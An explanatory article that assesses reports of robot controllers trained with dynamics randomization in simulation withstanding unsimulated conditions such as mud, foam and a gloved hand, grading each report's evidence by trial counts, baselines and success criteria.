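# Judging reports that robots trained in randomized simulation withstood conditions never simulated

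## How policies are trained in randomized simulation, and what "never simulated" means

Dynamics randomization is a way of training robot controllers in a computer simulation whose physical properties, such as friction, mass and motor strength, change at random from one practice run to the next. Engineers then load the trained controller onto a real robot, often with no further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Research groups have used this method with robot arms, walking robots and robot hands since the late 2010s. Some reported that their robots also coped with conditions the simulator had not contained, such as snow, mud, thick vegetation, a rubber glove or tied fingers.

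### Learning from reward in a simulator

The controller, called a policy, is a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. It is nearly always a neural network. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy for the A1, a four-legged robot of about 12 kg. The network received its previous command, a short summary of the surroundings and 30 numbers about the robot's own state. It returned target positions for the 12 motors 100 times a second. The robot used no camera, only proprioception, the sensing of its own body through joint encoders and an inertial sensor.

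Such a network learns to walk through reinforcement learning rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers define a reward, a number the robot receives at every time step, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that later runs earn more reward. Kumar and colleagues rewarded forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second and penalized wasted work, hard impacts, jerky torques and slipping feet. The robot learned to stand still when all the penalties applied in full from the start, so they phased them in.

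That kind of search also finds and uses a simulator's mistakes. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) observed in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* that learned policies tend to exploit quirks of the simulated physics and arrive at movements no real robot can perform. Engineers accept this because training on a real robot is worse. A walking robot with an untrained policy falls over constantly, and Kumar and colleagues doubted that anyone could safely collect even three to five minutes of real walking data with one. In simulation, falls do no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once.

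### Why mud, snow and cloth are expensive

Simulators for robot training usually treat every object as a rigid body. Six numbers specify the body's position and orientation, and six more specify its linear and angular velocity. Much of the computation at each step goes into finding the forces that keep touching bodies from passing through one another.

Mud does not fit this scheme, because a foot sinks into it, the resistance changes with depth, speed and direction, and the footprint is still there for the next step. *GM-Loco* (Kamohara, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoid robots on loose ground, notes that mainstream rigid-body simulators assume contact without penetration and therefore miss severe sinking and slipping. Cloth and rubber bend, so a position and an orientation are not enough to describe them.

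Physicists can compute all of this, but following individual grains often takes days of computing for one second of motion, according to *MILD* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Methods that treat the material as a continuum on a grid take less computing, but Kamohara and colleagues still judge them too demanding for the thousands of parallel simulations that reinforcement learning needs.

Simulating ground that collapses also takes a lot of memory, as Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*. Thousands of simulated robots can share one copy of solid ground because it never changes. If shared ground gave way under one robot, it would give way for all the others too, so each robot needs its own copy, and the copies fill the graphics card's memory. The researchers replaced the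 collapsing ground with computed forces and a small record per robot, which let them run over 100 times as many robots in the same memory as they could with terrain made of fine rigid blocks. For mud, they cite a report that no simulator suited to training learned controllers is available.

The gap is narrowing. *Alloy* (Gupta and Rohilla, 2026) presents an engine from Argon Robotics that simulates rigid robots, cloth, sand and liquids in one scene. By the company's own measurements, going from 1 to 64 parallel worlds on one graphics card raised the simulated time per second about 39-fold for a rigid robot arm, 20-fold for a cotton sheet and 13-fold for poured water. So the claim that a simulator could not have included some material, which was fair in 2020, is by late 2026 often a claim about how much computing it would take.

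### What dynamics randomization optimizes

Even among rigid bodies, nobody knows the real friction or the real motor strength exactly. Dynamics randomization answers this by giving up on a single best guess. In the definition of Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, the engineer sets up a family of simulators that differ in physical factors and draws one member at random at the start of each practice run, or episode. Peng and colleagues wrote the goal as a formula, which in shortened notation is:

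$$J(\pi)=\int G(\pi,\mu)\,\rho(\mu)\,d\mu$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mu$ is the list of physical parameters, drawn from a distribution $\rho$ that the engineer chose. $G(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward the policy collects in an episode under those parameters, averaged over the ways the episode can unfold. The integral averages $G$ over all values of $\mu$, giving more weight to likelier values. Training looks for the policy with the highest $J$. In their own experiment, in which a robot arm pushed a puck across a table, $\mu$ had 95 entries, including the mass of each link of the arm, the damping of each joint, the height of the table and the noise in the sensors.

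Kumar and colleagues drew the friction coefficient from a range of 0.05 to 4.5 and the payload from 0 to 6 kg, so one simulated robot might carry 5 kg over a nearly frictionless floor while another carries 1 kg over a high-friction one. In an invented example, a cautious gait scores 70 points in every draw, while a quick gait scores 100 in nine draws out of ten but falls and scores nothing in the tenth, where the load is heavy and the floor slick. The quick gait averages 90, so training would favour it.

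In the invented case, $J$ is an average over the range, so a policy with a high score can still fail regularly in some part of it. $J$ also has no term for a payload of 9 kg or for snow, so what the policy does in those conditions doesn't change it.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that a policy with the best possible average reward across the simulated family can come close to the best policy for the real robot without any real training data. When the family is finite and its members are clearly distinct, the shortfall in total reward grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof assumes that the real world is itself a member of the simulated family. It also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in bounded time, which is false for a robot that can break its own leg.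 Fickinger and colleagues fit the ranges to recordings from the real system, but their proof also assumes that the real world belongs to the family. A family of rigid floors does not include a bog, so neither proof applies to a robot in a bog. The policy may still walk there, but these proofs don't explain why.

Real conditions that are close to the simulated ones, but not among them, still count as never simulated. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a constructed example in which every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality, yet the policy with the best average performance still breaks a safety limit on the real system.

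Engineers might respond by making the ranges very wide, at some loss of performance. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger errors in the model but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative. Widening the ranges also adds no new parameters to the randomization. This is true even of automatic domain randomization, OpenAI's 2019 method of widening each range as the policy learns to perform well at its limits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the method adapts only the parameters somebody chose to randomize.

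### Memory, teacher and student

A policy that must work at every friction in the range would do better if it had the current value. No sensor on the robot measures friction directly, and a single snapshot of joint angles looks much the same on ice as on carpet. The difference shows over time, in how the joints respond to commands. Facebook AI's *AI now enables robots to adapt rapidly to changing real world conditions* (2021), the company's announcement of the A1 system, gives the example of a soft surface, on which the leg extends farther because the foot sinks in. Designers therefore give policies memory, either as a window of recent readings and commands or as a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from step to step. Kumar and colleagues used the last half second. Chen and colleagues showed that the policy with the best average over a randomized family depends in general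 on the history of the episode. Weak motors and a heavy load may produce the same sagging gait, however, and then the policy cannot tell them apart no matter how much history it has. Kumar and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to, so long as both causes call for the same correction.

Learning to walk and to infer the terrain at the same time is hard. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues tried training a policy on rough simulated terrain using only proprioception, but it failed to learn within a reasonable time. They instead used reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy with information that only a simulator can supply, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. A student policy, which received only the history of the robot's own sensors, then learned to reproduce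 the teacher's commands and its internal summary of the terrain. The student controlled the simulated robot while this training data was collected, so it practised on the situations its own errors led to. Only the student was used on the real robot. Kamohara and colleagues used the same scheme in 2026, with the stiffness of sand as the quantity hidden from the student. The teacher can only pass on what it learned from the conditions the simulator varies, so one trained only on rigid ground can't teach the student how to handle sinking.

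### Three senses of "never simulated"

Researchers use "never simulated" and similar phrases for three situations, and success would be much more surprising in some than in others.

**A value outside its range.** The simulator has a variable for the quantity, but the test value lies outside the range used in training. Kumar and colleagues trained with payloads up to 6 kg and tested up to 7 kg. Lee and colleagues also wrote that training had never simulated the 10 kg payload they strapped onto their robot, but any rigid-body simulator has a variable for mass. A policy that succeeds in such a test has extrapolated beyond the training range of a quantity that varied in training.

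In **a combination that never came up**, every value lies inside its range, but training never drew those values together. This is unavoidable with many parameters. Splitting each of the 95 ranges of Peng and colleagues into a lower and an upper half gives about 4 × 10²⁸ combinations of halves, and a training run covers only a tiny fraction of them. Any real robot therefore operates at a combination that training missed, so even ordinary zero-shot transfer depends on the policy interpolating between sampled combinations.

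A physical effect may never have been simulated because the simulator, as its builders set it up, has no variable that could be changed to produce it. The survey *World Models* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of randomization, which varies parameters inside a fixed physics engine whose structural assumptions, such as rigid contact, may be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in its list of simulation errors, separating incorrect parameter values from simplified models and from omitted effects, such as wear and heat.

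The striking reports claim this last kind of success. Lee and colleagues trained their controller only on rigid terrain without vegetation, and they list mud, snow, thick vegetation and gushing water among the conditions it never encountered in training. In what follows, an unsimulated condition is a material, object, fault or disturbance that the training simulator did not contain under that description. The phrase "under that description" matters because a simulator without branches may still have applied random sideways forces to the robot, and a policy that receives only joint measurements may not be able to distinguish a branch from such a force.

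### Two readings of the reports

On one reading, varied training in a simple simulated world produces general robustness. Lee and colleagues concluded that "simulating the astonishing variety of the physical world may not be necessary". Facebook AI went further and wrote that its robot could adjust to "situations programmers never even considered". The argument is that a policy that has to succeed across thousands of simulated worlds cannot rely on the peculiarities of any one of them. It has to learn to detect slips, trapped feet and missing support from its joint sensors and correct for them, whatever the cause. Mud and undergrowth affect the robot in these same ways, so on this view the same corrections work.

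People who hold this view credit more than randomization. Lee and colleagues randomized physical parameters and found it "not sufficient" for rough terrain. They name the memory, the teacher and a schedule of gradually harder terrain as crucial additions. Kumar and colleagues wrote that training should include the situations the robot will meet, which is a more modest idea than coping with the unforeseen.

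A sceptic would say that the reports show a few hand-picked successes, which may have causes other than randomization. Two groups partly support this view. Kamohara and colleagues accept that policies trained in randomized rigid simulation have walked robustly over natural terrain, but they describe the method as making up for a wrong contact model with exhaustive variation. Luo and colleagues say that such controllers perform considerably worse because they haven't been exposed to realistic soft ground. Both groups present their own soft-ground models, so they have a reason to find fault with rigid ones. A slow, careful gait or an accurate motor model could also get a robot through a patch of mud. Lee and colleagues used both, describing their robot's gait as fairly conservative and simulating its joints with a model learned from data.

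Demonstrations may show only successful trials, even when a team acts in good faith. If a team tries its robot on twenty surfaces and films only the six on which it walked well, the video will look the same whether the policy is robust in general or merely suited to those six. Neither Kamohara nor Luo and their colleagues allege such selection.

The readings lead to different expectations about conditions nobody has tried. If the robustness is general, a policy should cope with most new materials and faults that an outsider picks, with a success rate not far below the published one. If the published cases are a selection, the rate should drop sharply when someone other than the developers picks the conditions.

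## What the best-known reports tested and what they counted

A published success rate is useful only if the reader knows how many attempts were made, how another controller did in the same place, and what the researchers counted as success. Suppose a robot crosses a muddy field in nine attempts out of ten. If an older controller also manages nine, the mud was easy to cross, and if the crossing was only two metres long, the result shows little about either controller.

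Three reports from 2019 to 2021 popularized the idea that simulator-trained robots withstand conditions nobody simulated. They cover a walking robot at ETH Zurich, a cheaper one made by Unitree, and OpenAI's robot hand.

### ANYmal in the forest, in the laboratory and underground

In 2020 Lee and colleagues ran their controller on two generations of ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 44 kg. The generations differ in their limbs, weight and motors. Within a generation, every robot ran the same controller everywhere, with no tuning for each site. The researchers took the robots over mountain trails, loose rubble and snow-covered hills, through creeks, and into a damp forest.

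In the forest they also tested a baseline, the model-based controller that ANYmal robots had used before. It walked over flat, clear patches but often failed in loose branches, thick vegetation or mud. They write that their own controller "never failed in these experiments", but they don't report the number or length of the runs, or how often the robot fell with the older controller.

They did measure speed and energy use on three kinds of ground. For energy they used the mechanical cost of transport:

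$$\text{COT}=\frac{P^{+}}{m\,g\,v}$$

Here $P^{+}$ is the total positive mechanical power of the 12 motors, $mg$ is the robot's weight and $v$ is its speed. A lower value means less work per metre travelled.

| | Moss | Mud | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the new controller (m/s) | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Speed of the older controller (m/s) | 0.199 | 0.197 | no figure |
| Cost of transport, new controller | 0.423 | 0.692 | 1.23 |
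| Cost of transport, older controller | 0.625 | 0.931 | no figure |

Lee and colleagues point out that these numbers overstate the older controller's performance. When it fell, a person set it up again in a more stable position, and its averages include only the stretches on which it walked.

However, the comparison may exaggerate the new controller's advantage, because that controller receives only a direction and sets its own speed, while the operator gives the older one a target speed. The older controller averaged 0.199 and 0.197 m/s, almost exactly the 0.2 m/s that the researchers commanded in one indoor test, where they also ran it at its maximum of 0.6 m/s. If they commanded 0.2 m/s in the forest as well, the speed gap partly reflects the command. The energy gap would shrink too. Multiplying each cost of transport by its speed gives the power per unit of weight, and the older controller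 used less power than the new one on both moss and mud. Its cost of transport is higher only because it covered less ground in the same time. The older controller's falls are therefore better evidence of the new one's advantage than the speeds are, but nobody published a count of the falls.

In the laboratory tests, which counted successes, the robot walked straight at a single step for ten seconds. A trial succeeded if both the front and hind legs got over the step. Lee and colleagues ran ten trials at each step height and tested the older controller at both of its speeds. The new controller did better both stepping up and stepping down. The older one often caught a foot on the edge and fell.

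The robot then carried a 10 kg payload, 22.7% of its weight, that training had never included. The new controller still climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the older one climbed none at any speed. In tests of eight walking directions on flat ground, the older controller drifted by as much as about 30 degrees when walking sideways, and the new one's average error stayed within 10 degrees with or without the load.

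The researchers support the results of two other indoor tests with video but give no counts. On a wet whiteboard, the robot lost its balance and fell with the older controller but kept walking in the commanded direction with the new one. With the new controller, it also walked over loose boards that shifted under its feet.

The most demanding test took place at the Urban Circuit of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held by the US defence research agency in which robots map and search underground spaces. Operators could steer the robots remotely but not touch them, so the team lost any robot that fell and couldn't get up. The controller drove two ANYmal robots in four 60-minute missions without a failure, and one of them went down a staircase that sloped at about 45 degrees.

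Those missions matter for judging the report because the research group did not design the course. They also have a stated number of runs and a duration, which the forest test lacks. They are weaker evidence about unsimulated conditions, since Lee and colleagues list hills, steps and stairs among their training terrains and an urban underground site consists largely of such shapes. The team also did not run any other controller on the same missions.

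### The A1 on trails and building rubble

Kumar and colleagues' 2021 paper reported more percentages and used a much cheaper robot, the A1. Their system, RMA, has a separate network called the adaptation module that summarizes the surroundings for the walking network.

Outdoors, the robot succeeded in every trial on sand, mud and dirt, in tall vegetation, across a bush and down a mud pile. It succeeded in 70% of trials on stairs along a hiking trail, and in 80% on a cement pile and a pile of pebbles, both on ground that sloped steeply sideways. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden drops on the way downstairs or to rocks that blocked several legs at once. A report that includes failures and their causes deserves more trust than one that includes only successes.

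None of these outdoor rates comes with a number of trials, but some of them imply a minimum. The 70% rate on the stairs requires at least ten trials, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 70%. The 80% rate on the piles could come from as few as five, and the single figure doesn't show whether the two piles were pooled or each came out at 80%. The 100% rates on sand, mud and grass could come from two trials or fifty, so a reader knows least about the three highest rates.

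Kumar and colleagues did not test a baseline outdoors, so the controller Unitree ships with the A1 might also have crossed the sand. They also did not give a distance or duration for the outdoor walks.

"RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots" reports more systematic tests indoors, comparing RMA with Unitree's controller and with RMA with its adaptation module switched off. Each method got five trials per task. If a method failed drastically, the researchers stopped after two trials to spare the hardware and recorded a failure, so some of the baselines' failures are based on two attempts.

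Two of the indoor tasks used soft foam, which the rigid simulator did not include. The robot had to walk 60 cm over a memory-foam mattress and 180 cm over foam raised in the middle. RMA succeeded in every trial on both. Unitree's controller failed on the uneven foam, mostly because its footholds gave way. The paper states the number of trials.

At 0.35 m/s, the highest speed rewarded in training, the robot crosses the mattress in under two seconds and the uneven foam in about five, so it might reach the far edge even while slowly losing its balance.

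In the payload test, the robot had to carry a weight for three metres. With RMA, it carried up to 12 kg, which is its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training, with what Kumar and colleagues call a high success rate. With Unitree's controller, it started to sag and perform worse at 8 kg, above the advertised limit of 5 kg. With RMA but no adaptation module, it mostly stayed upright above 8 kg but did not move forward. The result depends on how success is defined, because this last version would have scored almost perfectly if the test had counted only falls.

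In another test, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet and succeeded in 90% of runs. Kumar and colleagues do not state the number of runs, but a 90% success rate requires at least ten, more than the standard five for indoor tests.

### A robot hand with a glove on

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest case of a report that carefully counts some results and demonstrates others without counting them. The robot hand had five fingers. Cameras tracked the cube, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. Ordinary puzzle software worked out the moves, and a policy trained with automatic domain randomization carried them out by turning the top face a quarter turn or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

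"Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand" used the same scramble in every counted trial, drawn at random from the software used at official cubing competitions. The hand started from a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it and easier to set up without human error. The sequence needed 43 successful steps, made up of 26 turns and 17 flips. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one step without finishing it, or completed 50 steps. Each policy got ten trials.

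The best policy completed at least half the scramble (22 steps) in 60% of its trials and the full scramble in 20%. It got the face angles from sensors inside a modified cube. When the angles came from camera images instead, the rates fell to 20% and 0%. A policy trained with randomization ranges set by hand never reached the halfway mark.

Akkaya and colleagues also published the number of steps in every trial. For the best policy these were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. One trial ended one step short of a full scramble. If the halfway mark had been 23 steps, the success rate would have been 40%, and at 21 steps it would have been 70%. Readers can work this out only because the paper lists every trial. At the policy's average speed, a full scramble takes about seven minutes, far longer than a walk across a mattress.

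The researchers treated the unsimulated conditions differently, writing that "we do not quantify these experiments". They put a rubber glove on the hand, which changed its friction and shape, strapped fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. They report that the policy could still perform multiple turns and flips under all these conditions without having trained on them. A video shows examples.

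The policy averaged 26.8 steps without interference, so it would still be true that the gloved hand made "multiple" turns and flips if the glove had cut that average to five. The demonstration shows that the policy did not fail immediately when the hand changed, but not how much the glove reduced its performance. Nobody claims that the gloved hand solved the cube.

The same report contains another, accidental test of changed hardware, this time with numerical results. In an earlier project, OpenAI had trained a policy to turn a plain block in the hand, also in randomized simulation. Between the projects, the engineers extended the rubber on the fingertips, moved cables inside the fingers and enlarged a pulley in the wrist. They then ran the old policy, unchanged, for ten trials. The average number of times in a row it reached the target orientation fell from 18.8 in the original trials to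 4.0 on the modified equipment, and the median fell from 13 to 2. Akkaya and colleagues presume that the changes to the setup caused the drop.

The old block policy lost almost four-fifths of its average performance, but it still succeeded at least twice in six of the ten trials. Someone who filmed only those six trials could truthfully have written that the policy still performed multiple rotations on altered hardware. This result does not show that the cube policy was equally fragile, because the cube policy's training ranges were much wider.

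### A bag of chips under the puck

In their 2017 puck-pushing study, Peng and colleagues tested an altered puck with a packet of chips attached to its underside. The packet made the puck slide more easily, and its loose contents changed how the puck touched the table. A trial succeeded if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target, roughly the puck's radius.

The policy succeeded at a rate of 0.91 ± 0.04 with the bag and 0.89 ± 0.06 without it. The second figure comes from 28 trials. For the bag they state no number, but a reader can work it out approximately. The values after the ± signs in their results match the standard error of a proportion, which measures how much a success rate would vary from one batch of $n$ trials to the next:

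$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula gives 0.059 for $p=0.89$ and $n=28$, which rounds to the published 0.06, and it also fits the other policies they tested on the real arm. If it also applies to the altered puck, a rate of 0.91 with an error of 0.04 implies about 40 to 70 trials. That would make the puck test, which comes from the oldest of these reports, one of the better-tested altered conditions in this literature.

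The test lacks a demanding comparison because only the policy with memory pushed the altered puck. The memoryless policy succeeded in 67% of its trials with the ordinary puck, and nobody knows whether the bag would have lowered that rate. The slippery bag may not have made the task harder, and training had already varied the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5.

### Humanoids, flat-floor training and locked knees

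*Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) reports outdoor tests of Digit, a humanoid robot about 1.6 m tall that weighs about 45 kg and walks without cameras. The researchers first trained a network to predict the next command in recordings of flat-ground walking, which included human movements. They then improved it by reinforcement learning on uneven simulated ground. The training included no mud, water, sand, wood chips or vegetation.

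Over about two weeks the robot completed five hikes near Berkeley with a combined length of 4.3 miles, and it walked up and down San Francisco streets with slopes of over 31%. Whole trails leave less room for picking favourable spots than short clips do, but the researchers chose the trails, and in their account of the hikes they did not report how many times the robot stumbled, was caught or was restarted. They compared the policy with an earlier one only in simulation, so the hikes cannot show how much the new training method contributed. In those simulations, with 256 trials per experiment, the new policy did much better uphill and about equally well downhill.

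In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) trained a four-legged robot in a much simpler simulation than Digit's, with only a flat floor. Their policy sets both the joints' target positions and how stiffly the joints hold them. Outdoors the robot walked on mud, grass, stones and sand, though after flat-floor training even a gravel path was new to it. The outdoor evidence consists of photographs and a video, with no count of attempts and no comparison with another controller.

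They also put 5 kg on the robot while it walked, more than the 3 kg maximum in training, and recorded that the policy stiffened the legs and kept a proper gait. Their success rates come from a different test, in which they pushed a simulated robot sideways, forwards or backwards for a tenth of a second. Training had included pushes of 50 to 150 newtons. The version they preferred recovered from 85.65% of all pushes below 300 newtons, and two policies with fixed stiffness recovered from 83.08% and 81.77%. Those figures combine pushes as strong as those in training with stronger ones. If the pushes were spread evenly between 50 and 300 newtons, the preferred version recovered from about 76% of those stronger than any in training. None of these results measure how well the robot walks on mud, which the simulator did not contain.

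Newer work tests faults in the robot's own body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single policy on many different computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. They used no commercial robots in training, then ran the policy on four real ones from Unitree. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, which training had not covered, it walked on its other three legs. They locked the wheels of another, added weight, and attached stilts. Skild AI, where they work, reports that a robot reduced to three working legs first tipped forward, then shifted its weight back, and walked after two or three seconds.

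Liu and colleagues present the real-robot faults as demonstrations, in a figure and videos. The results they tabulate come from simulation and measure whether the policy can control an unfamiliar robot, not how it handles faults. They simulated ten commercial robots in 1,000 environments each, with rough ground and stronger randomization than usual, and scored the distance covered towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

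The policy scored 0.96 on average. A policy trained specifically for each robot scored 0.99, and a simpler recurrent network trained on the same generated robots scored 0.37. These results come from large samples with good baselines, but none of the tests included a locked knee. A reader who sees the video and the table on neighbouring pages could easily trust the video as much as the table.

Success is also harder to define for this system, because its policy remembers earlier attempts, including falls, and uses them to do better on the next. In simulation, five seconds of practice raised the score on the TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, from 0.87 to 0.96. A report on such a policy has to specify whether it counts the first attempt or a later one, since a robot that falls once before it can walk on three legs may be useless on a staircase.

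### Grading the evidence

The table sorts the conditions by how well the results were counted, from a stated number of trials with a baseline down to pictures and video. The grade reflects how much a reader can check, not how well the robot performed.

| Evidence | Condition | Trials on the real robot | Baseline in the same condition | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted, with a baseline | A1 on a foam mattress and uneven foam (Kumar and colleagues) | 5 per controller, 2 after a drastic failure | Unitree's controller; RMA without adaptation | Crossing 60 cm or 180 cm |
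| Counted, with a baseline | ANYmal climbing a step with a 10 kg payload (Lee and colleagues) | 10 per step height | Older controller | All legs over the step |
| Counted, no baseline | ANYmal in the Subterranean Challenge (Lee and colleagues) | 4 missions of 60 minutes | None | No failure of the controller |
| Counted, no baseline | Digit on trails with mud, water and vegetation (Radosavovic and colleagues) | 5 hikes, 4.3 miles in all | None | Completing the hike |
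| Measured, number of trials missing | Puck with a bag of chips (Peng and colleagues) | Not stated; about 40 to 70 by calculation | Same policy, ordinary puck | Puck within 7 cm of the target |
| Measured, number of trials missing | ANYmal on moss, mud and vegetation (Lee and colleagues) | Not stated | Older controller | Speed, energy use, no failures |
| Measured, number of trials missing | A1 on sand, mud, grass, trail stairs and rubble (Kumar and colleagues) | Not stated; at least 10 on the stairs by calculation | None | Share of trials completed |
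| Pictures or video | ANYmal on a wet whiteboard (Lee and colleagues) | Not stated | Older controller, which fell | Walking in the commanded direction |
| Pictures or video | Robot hand with glove, tied fingers, blanket, pen and giraffe (Akkaya and colleagues) | Not counted | None | "Multiple" turns and flips |
| Pictures or video | Quadruped from flat-floor training on mud, grass and sand (Spoljaric and colleagues) | Not stated | None | Walking |
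| Pictures or video | Quadruped with a locked knee (Liu and colleagues) | Shown in a figure and video | None shown | Walking on three legs |

These reports are best known for tests with mud, snow, undergrowth and the rubber glove, none of which appear in the top two rows. Those rows do include a payload and some foam, but only the foam is a material the simulator lacked. The best-documented success on an unsimulated material in this group is therefore five walks across a mattress and five across uneven foam.

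The pattern has practical causes, so an uncounted outdoor test is no sign of bad faith. Kumar and colleagues tested only two baselines in the real world because falls damage the robot. Akkaya and colleagues tested only a few policies on the real hand because each run was expensive. In the forest, a person had to put the ANYmal back on its feet each time it fell under the older controller.

A test without a trial count is more informative if it includes a baseline. Lee and colleagues gave no number of trials for their forest walks, but they showed a competent controller falling repeatedly in the same place, so the ground was not easy. This makes the walks more informative than the A1's perfect score on sand. Without a trial count, though, we can't tell how often the new controller would have fallen over a longer distance.

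## Checking whether the condition was covered by the training after all

In simulation, a random sideways force can approximate the effect of a branch. Slippery floors, random shoves and feet that land lower than expected can similarly approximate the effects of mud. If training included them, a robot's success in mud is less surprising than it seems.

Most teams publish a table of the quantities they varied in training, often in an appendix, which a reader can compare with the condition. The table is unlikely to list a condition such as mud by name, so the reader has to break it down into effects, such as a foot that sinks, slides, or sticks when the leg lifts, and look for a simulated quantity that produces each one. Whether the two match also depends on the size of the effect, where it acts, and whether it can start in the middle of a run. Any effect without a match in the table is the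 new part of the condition.

### When two worlds look the same to a policy

A policy acts only on sensor readings and its own past commands. For the A1 robot, Kumar and colleagues fed the adaptation module 30 readings and 12 commands for each of the last 50 time steps, or 2,100 numbers. If a patch of wet leaves produces the same 2,100 numbers as a simulated floor with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the robot responds to both the same way.

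An unsimulated condition therefore counts as covered in effect if some simulated draw gives nearly the same history of readings and commands over the length of the policy's memory. Let $Q_c$ be the distribution of histories that the policy produces in the real condition $c$. Let $P_\mu$ be the distribution that the same policy produces in the simulator with physical parameters $\mu$, under the same steering commands. The coverage gap is the distance from the real condition to the closest draw that training could have made:

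$$\Delta(c)=\min_{\mu\ \text{in the training range}} d(Q_c,P_\mu),\qquad d(Q,P)=\max_{A}\,\lvert Q(A)-P(A)\rvert$$

Here $A$ is any set of histories, for example those in which the left front foot stops in mid-swing. The distance $d$ is the largest difference, over all such sets, in how often the two worlds produce a history in $A$. It is 0 if the two worlds have the same distribution of histories and 1 if their distributions don't overlap.

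If the training covered the condition, the real success rate should be close to the simulated rate in the closest draw. That rate may be low, because training optimizes only average performance over all draws, and the policy may usually fall in that one.

A longer memory can only make two worlds easier for a controller to tell apart. The A1's controller has a history of half a second and ANYmal's has two seconds, while OpenAI's hand used a recurrent network that can carry information through a whole trial. A condition may therefore be covered for the A1 but not for the hand.

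Even a small distance between simulated and real histories can allow frequent falls. Suppose the distance between half-second histories is 0.01 for the closest simulated draw, and the simulated robot never falls in that draw. The real robot may then fall in up to 1% of half-second windows. A minute contains 120 of them, so that allows about one fall a minute. Predicting falls over a whole walk requires comparing histories as long as the walk.

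### How OpenAI's simulator disturbed the hand

The Rubik's cube project has one of the longest lists of training variations in this literature, and automatic domain randomization (ADR) set their ranges. Each range starts as a single value, which the engineers calibrated on the real hand. ADR then picks one parameter at random, sets it to the lower or upper end of its range, draws the other parameters from their current ranges, and counts how many turns and flips the policy completes. Once it has 240 such counts for one end, it averages them and moves that end outward by 0.02 if the average is at least 20, or inward by the same amount if it is 10 or less.

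These steps are on an internal scale. For sliding friction, the simulator multiplies the calibrated value by $e^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the internal value, so one step changes friction by about 2%. By the end of training, the cube's edge ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s².

Akkaya and colleagues also give the average logarithm of the range widths, which is 0.479 for their best policy, so a typical range was about $e^{0.479}\approx1.6$ internal units wide. If the range for sliding friction was that wide and centred on the calibrated value, it ran from roughly 0.45 to 2.2 times that value, which matters for judging whether the training covered the glove.

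Because ADR cannot add effects that the simulator lacks, the researchers used a random network adversary to imitate whatever nobody had modelled. The adversary is a small neural network with random weights, which the program redraws at the start of each episode and then leaves alone. It receives the positions of the fingertips and the state of the cube, and it outputs a command for each joint of the hand. The simulated hand executes a mixture of this command and the policy's own. For joint $j$:

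$$a_j=(1-\alpha_j)\,a_j^{\text{policy}}+\alpha_j\,a_j^{\text{adversary}},\qquad 0\le\alpha_j\le1$$

Commands are changes in joint position. Suppose $\alpha_j=0.3$, the policy commands a joint to bend by 4 degrees, and the adversary commands it to straighten by 6. The joint then bends by $0.7\times4-0.3\times6=1$ degree. The program draws $\alpha_j$ separately for every joint, so in one episode the thumb may follow the policy almost exactly while a joint in the ring finger hardly responds to it.

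The adversary also pushes and twists the cube. For each of the cube's 26 small pieces, or cubelets, it generates a force and a torque, scales them to the piece's mass and inertia, and multiplies them by a strength $\beta$ that the program draws for each piece. ADR widens the ranges of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as it does the other ranges. Unlike ordinary random noise, the disturbance depends on where the fingers and cube are, by a rule that stays the same throughout an episode.

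### The pen, the straps, the glove and the blanket

The pokes with a pen and a plush giraffe come closest to something in training. A poke pushes on one or a few cubelets, and the adversary applied forces to all of them in every episode in which $\beta$ was above zero. Unlike the simulated forces, though, a pen held in place can stop a face from turning. The strength of the simulated forces is also uncertain, because the published final ranges do not include $\beta$. For a rough sense of scale, raising gravity from 9.8 to 14 m/s² adds about 0.4 newtons to the weight of a 90-gram cube, and a person could easily push harder than that with a pen.

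**Tied fingers** have a partial counterpart in the training. The policy receives the positions of the fingertips but not the hand's joint angles, so it can detect a strap only when a fingertip fails to go where the policy sends it. A joint with $\alpha_j$ close to 1 has the same effect. The simulator also varied motor strength, joint stiffness and joint limits, and a weak, stiff joint with a narrow range behaves much like a strapped one. But a strap also makes one finger drag another along. The adversary receives all the fingertip positions, so it could in principle imitate this, but its weights are random, so it would rarely move one finger in step with its neighbour.

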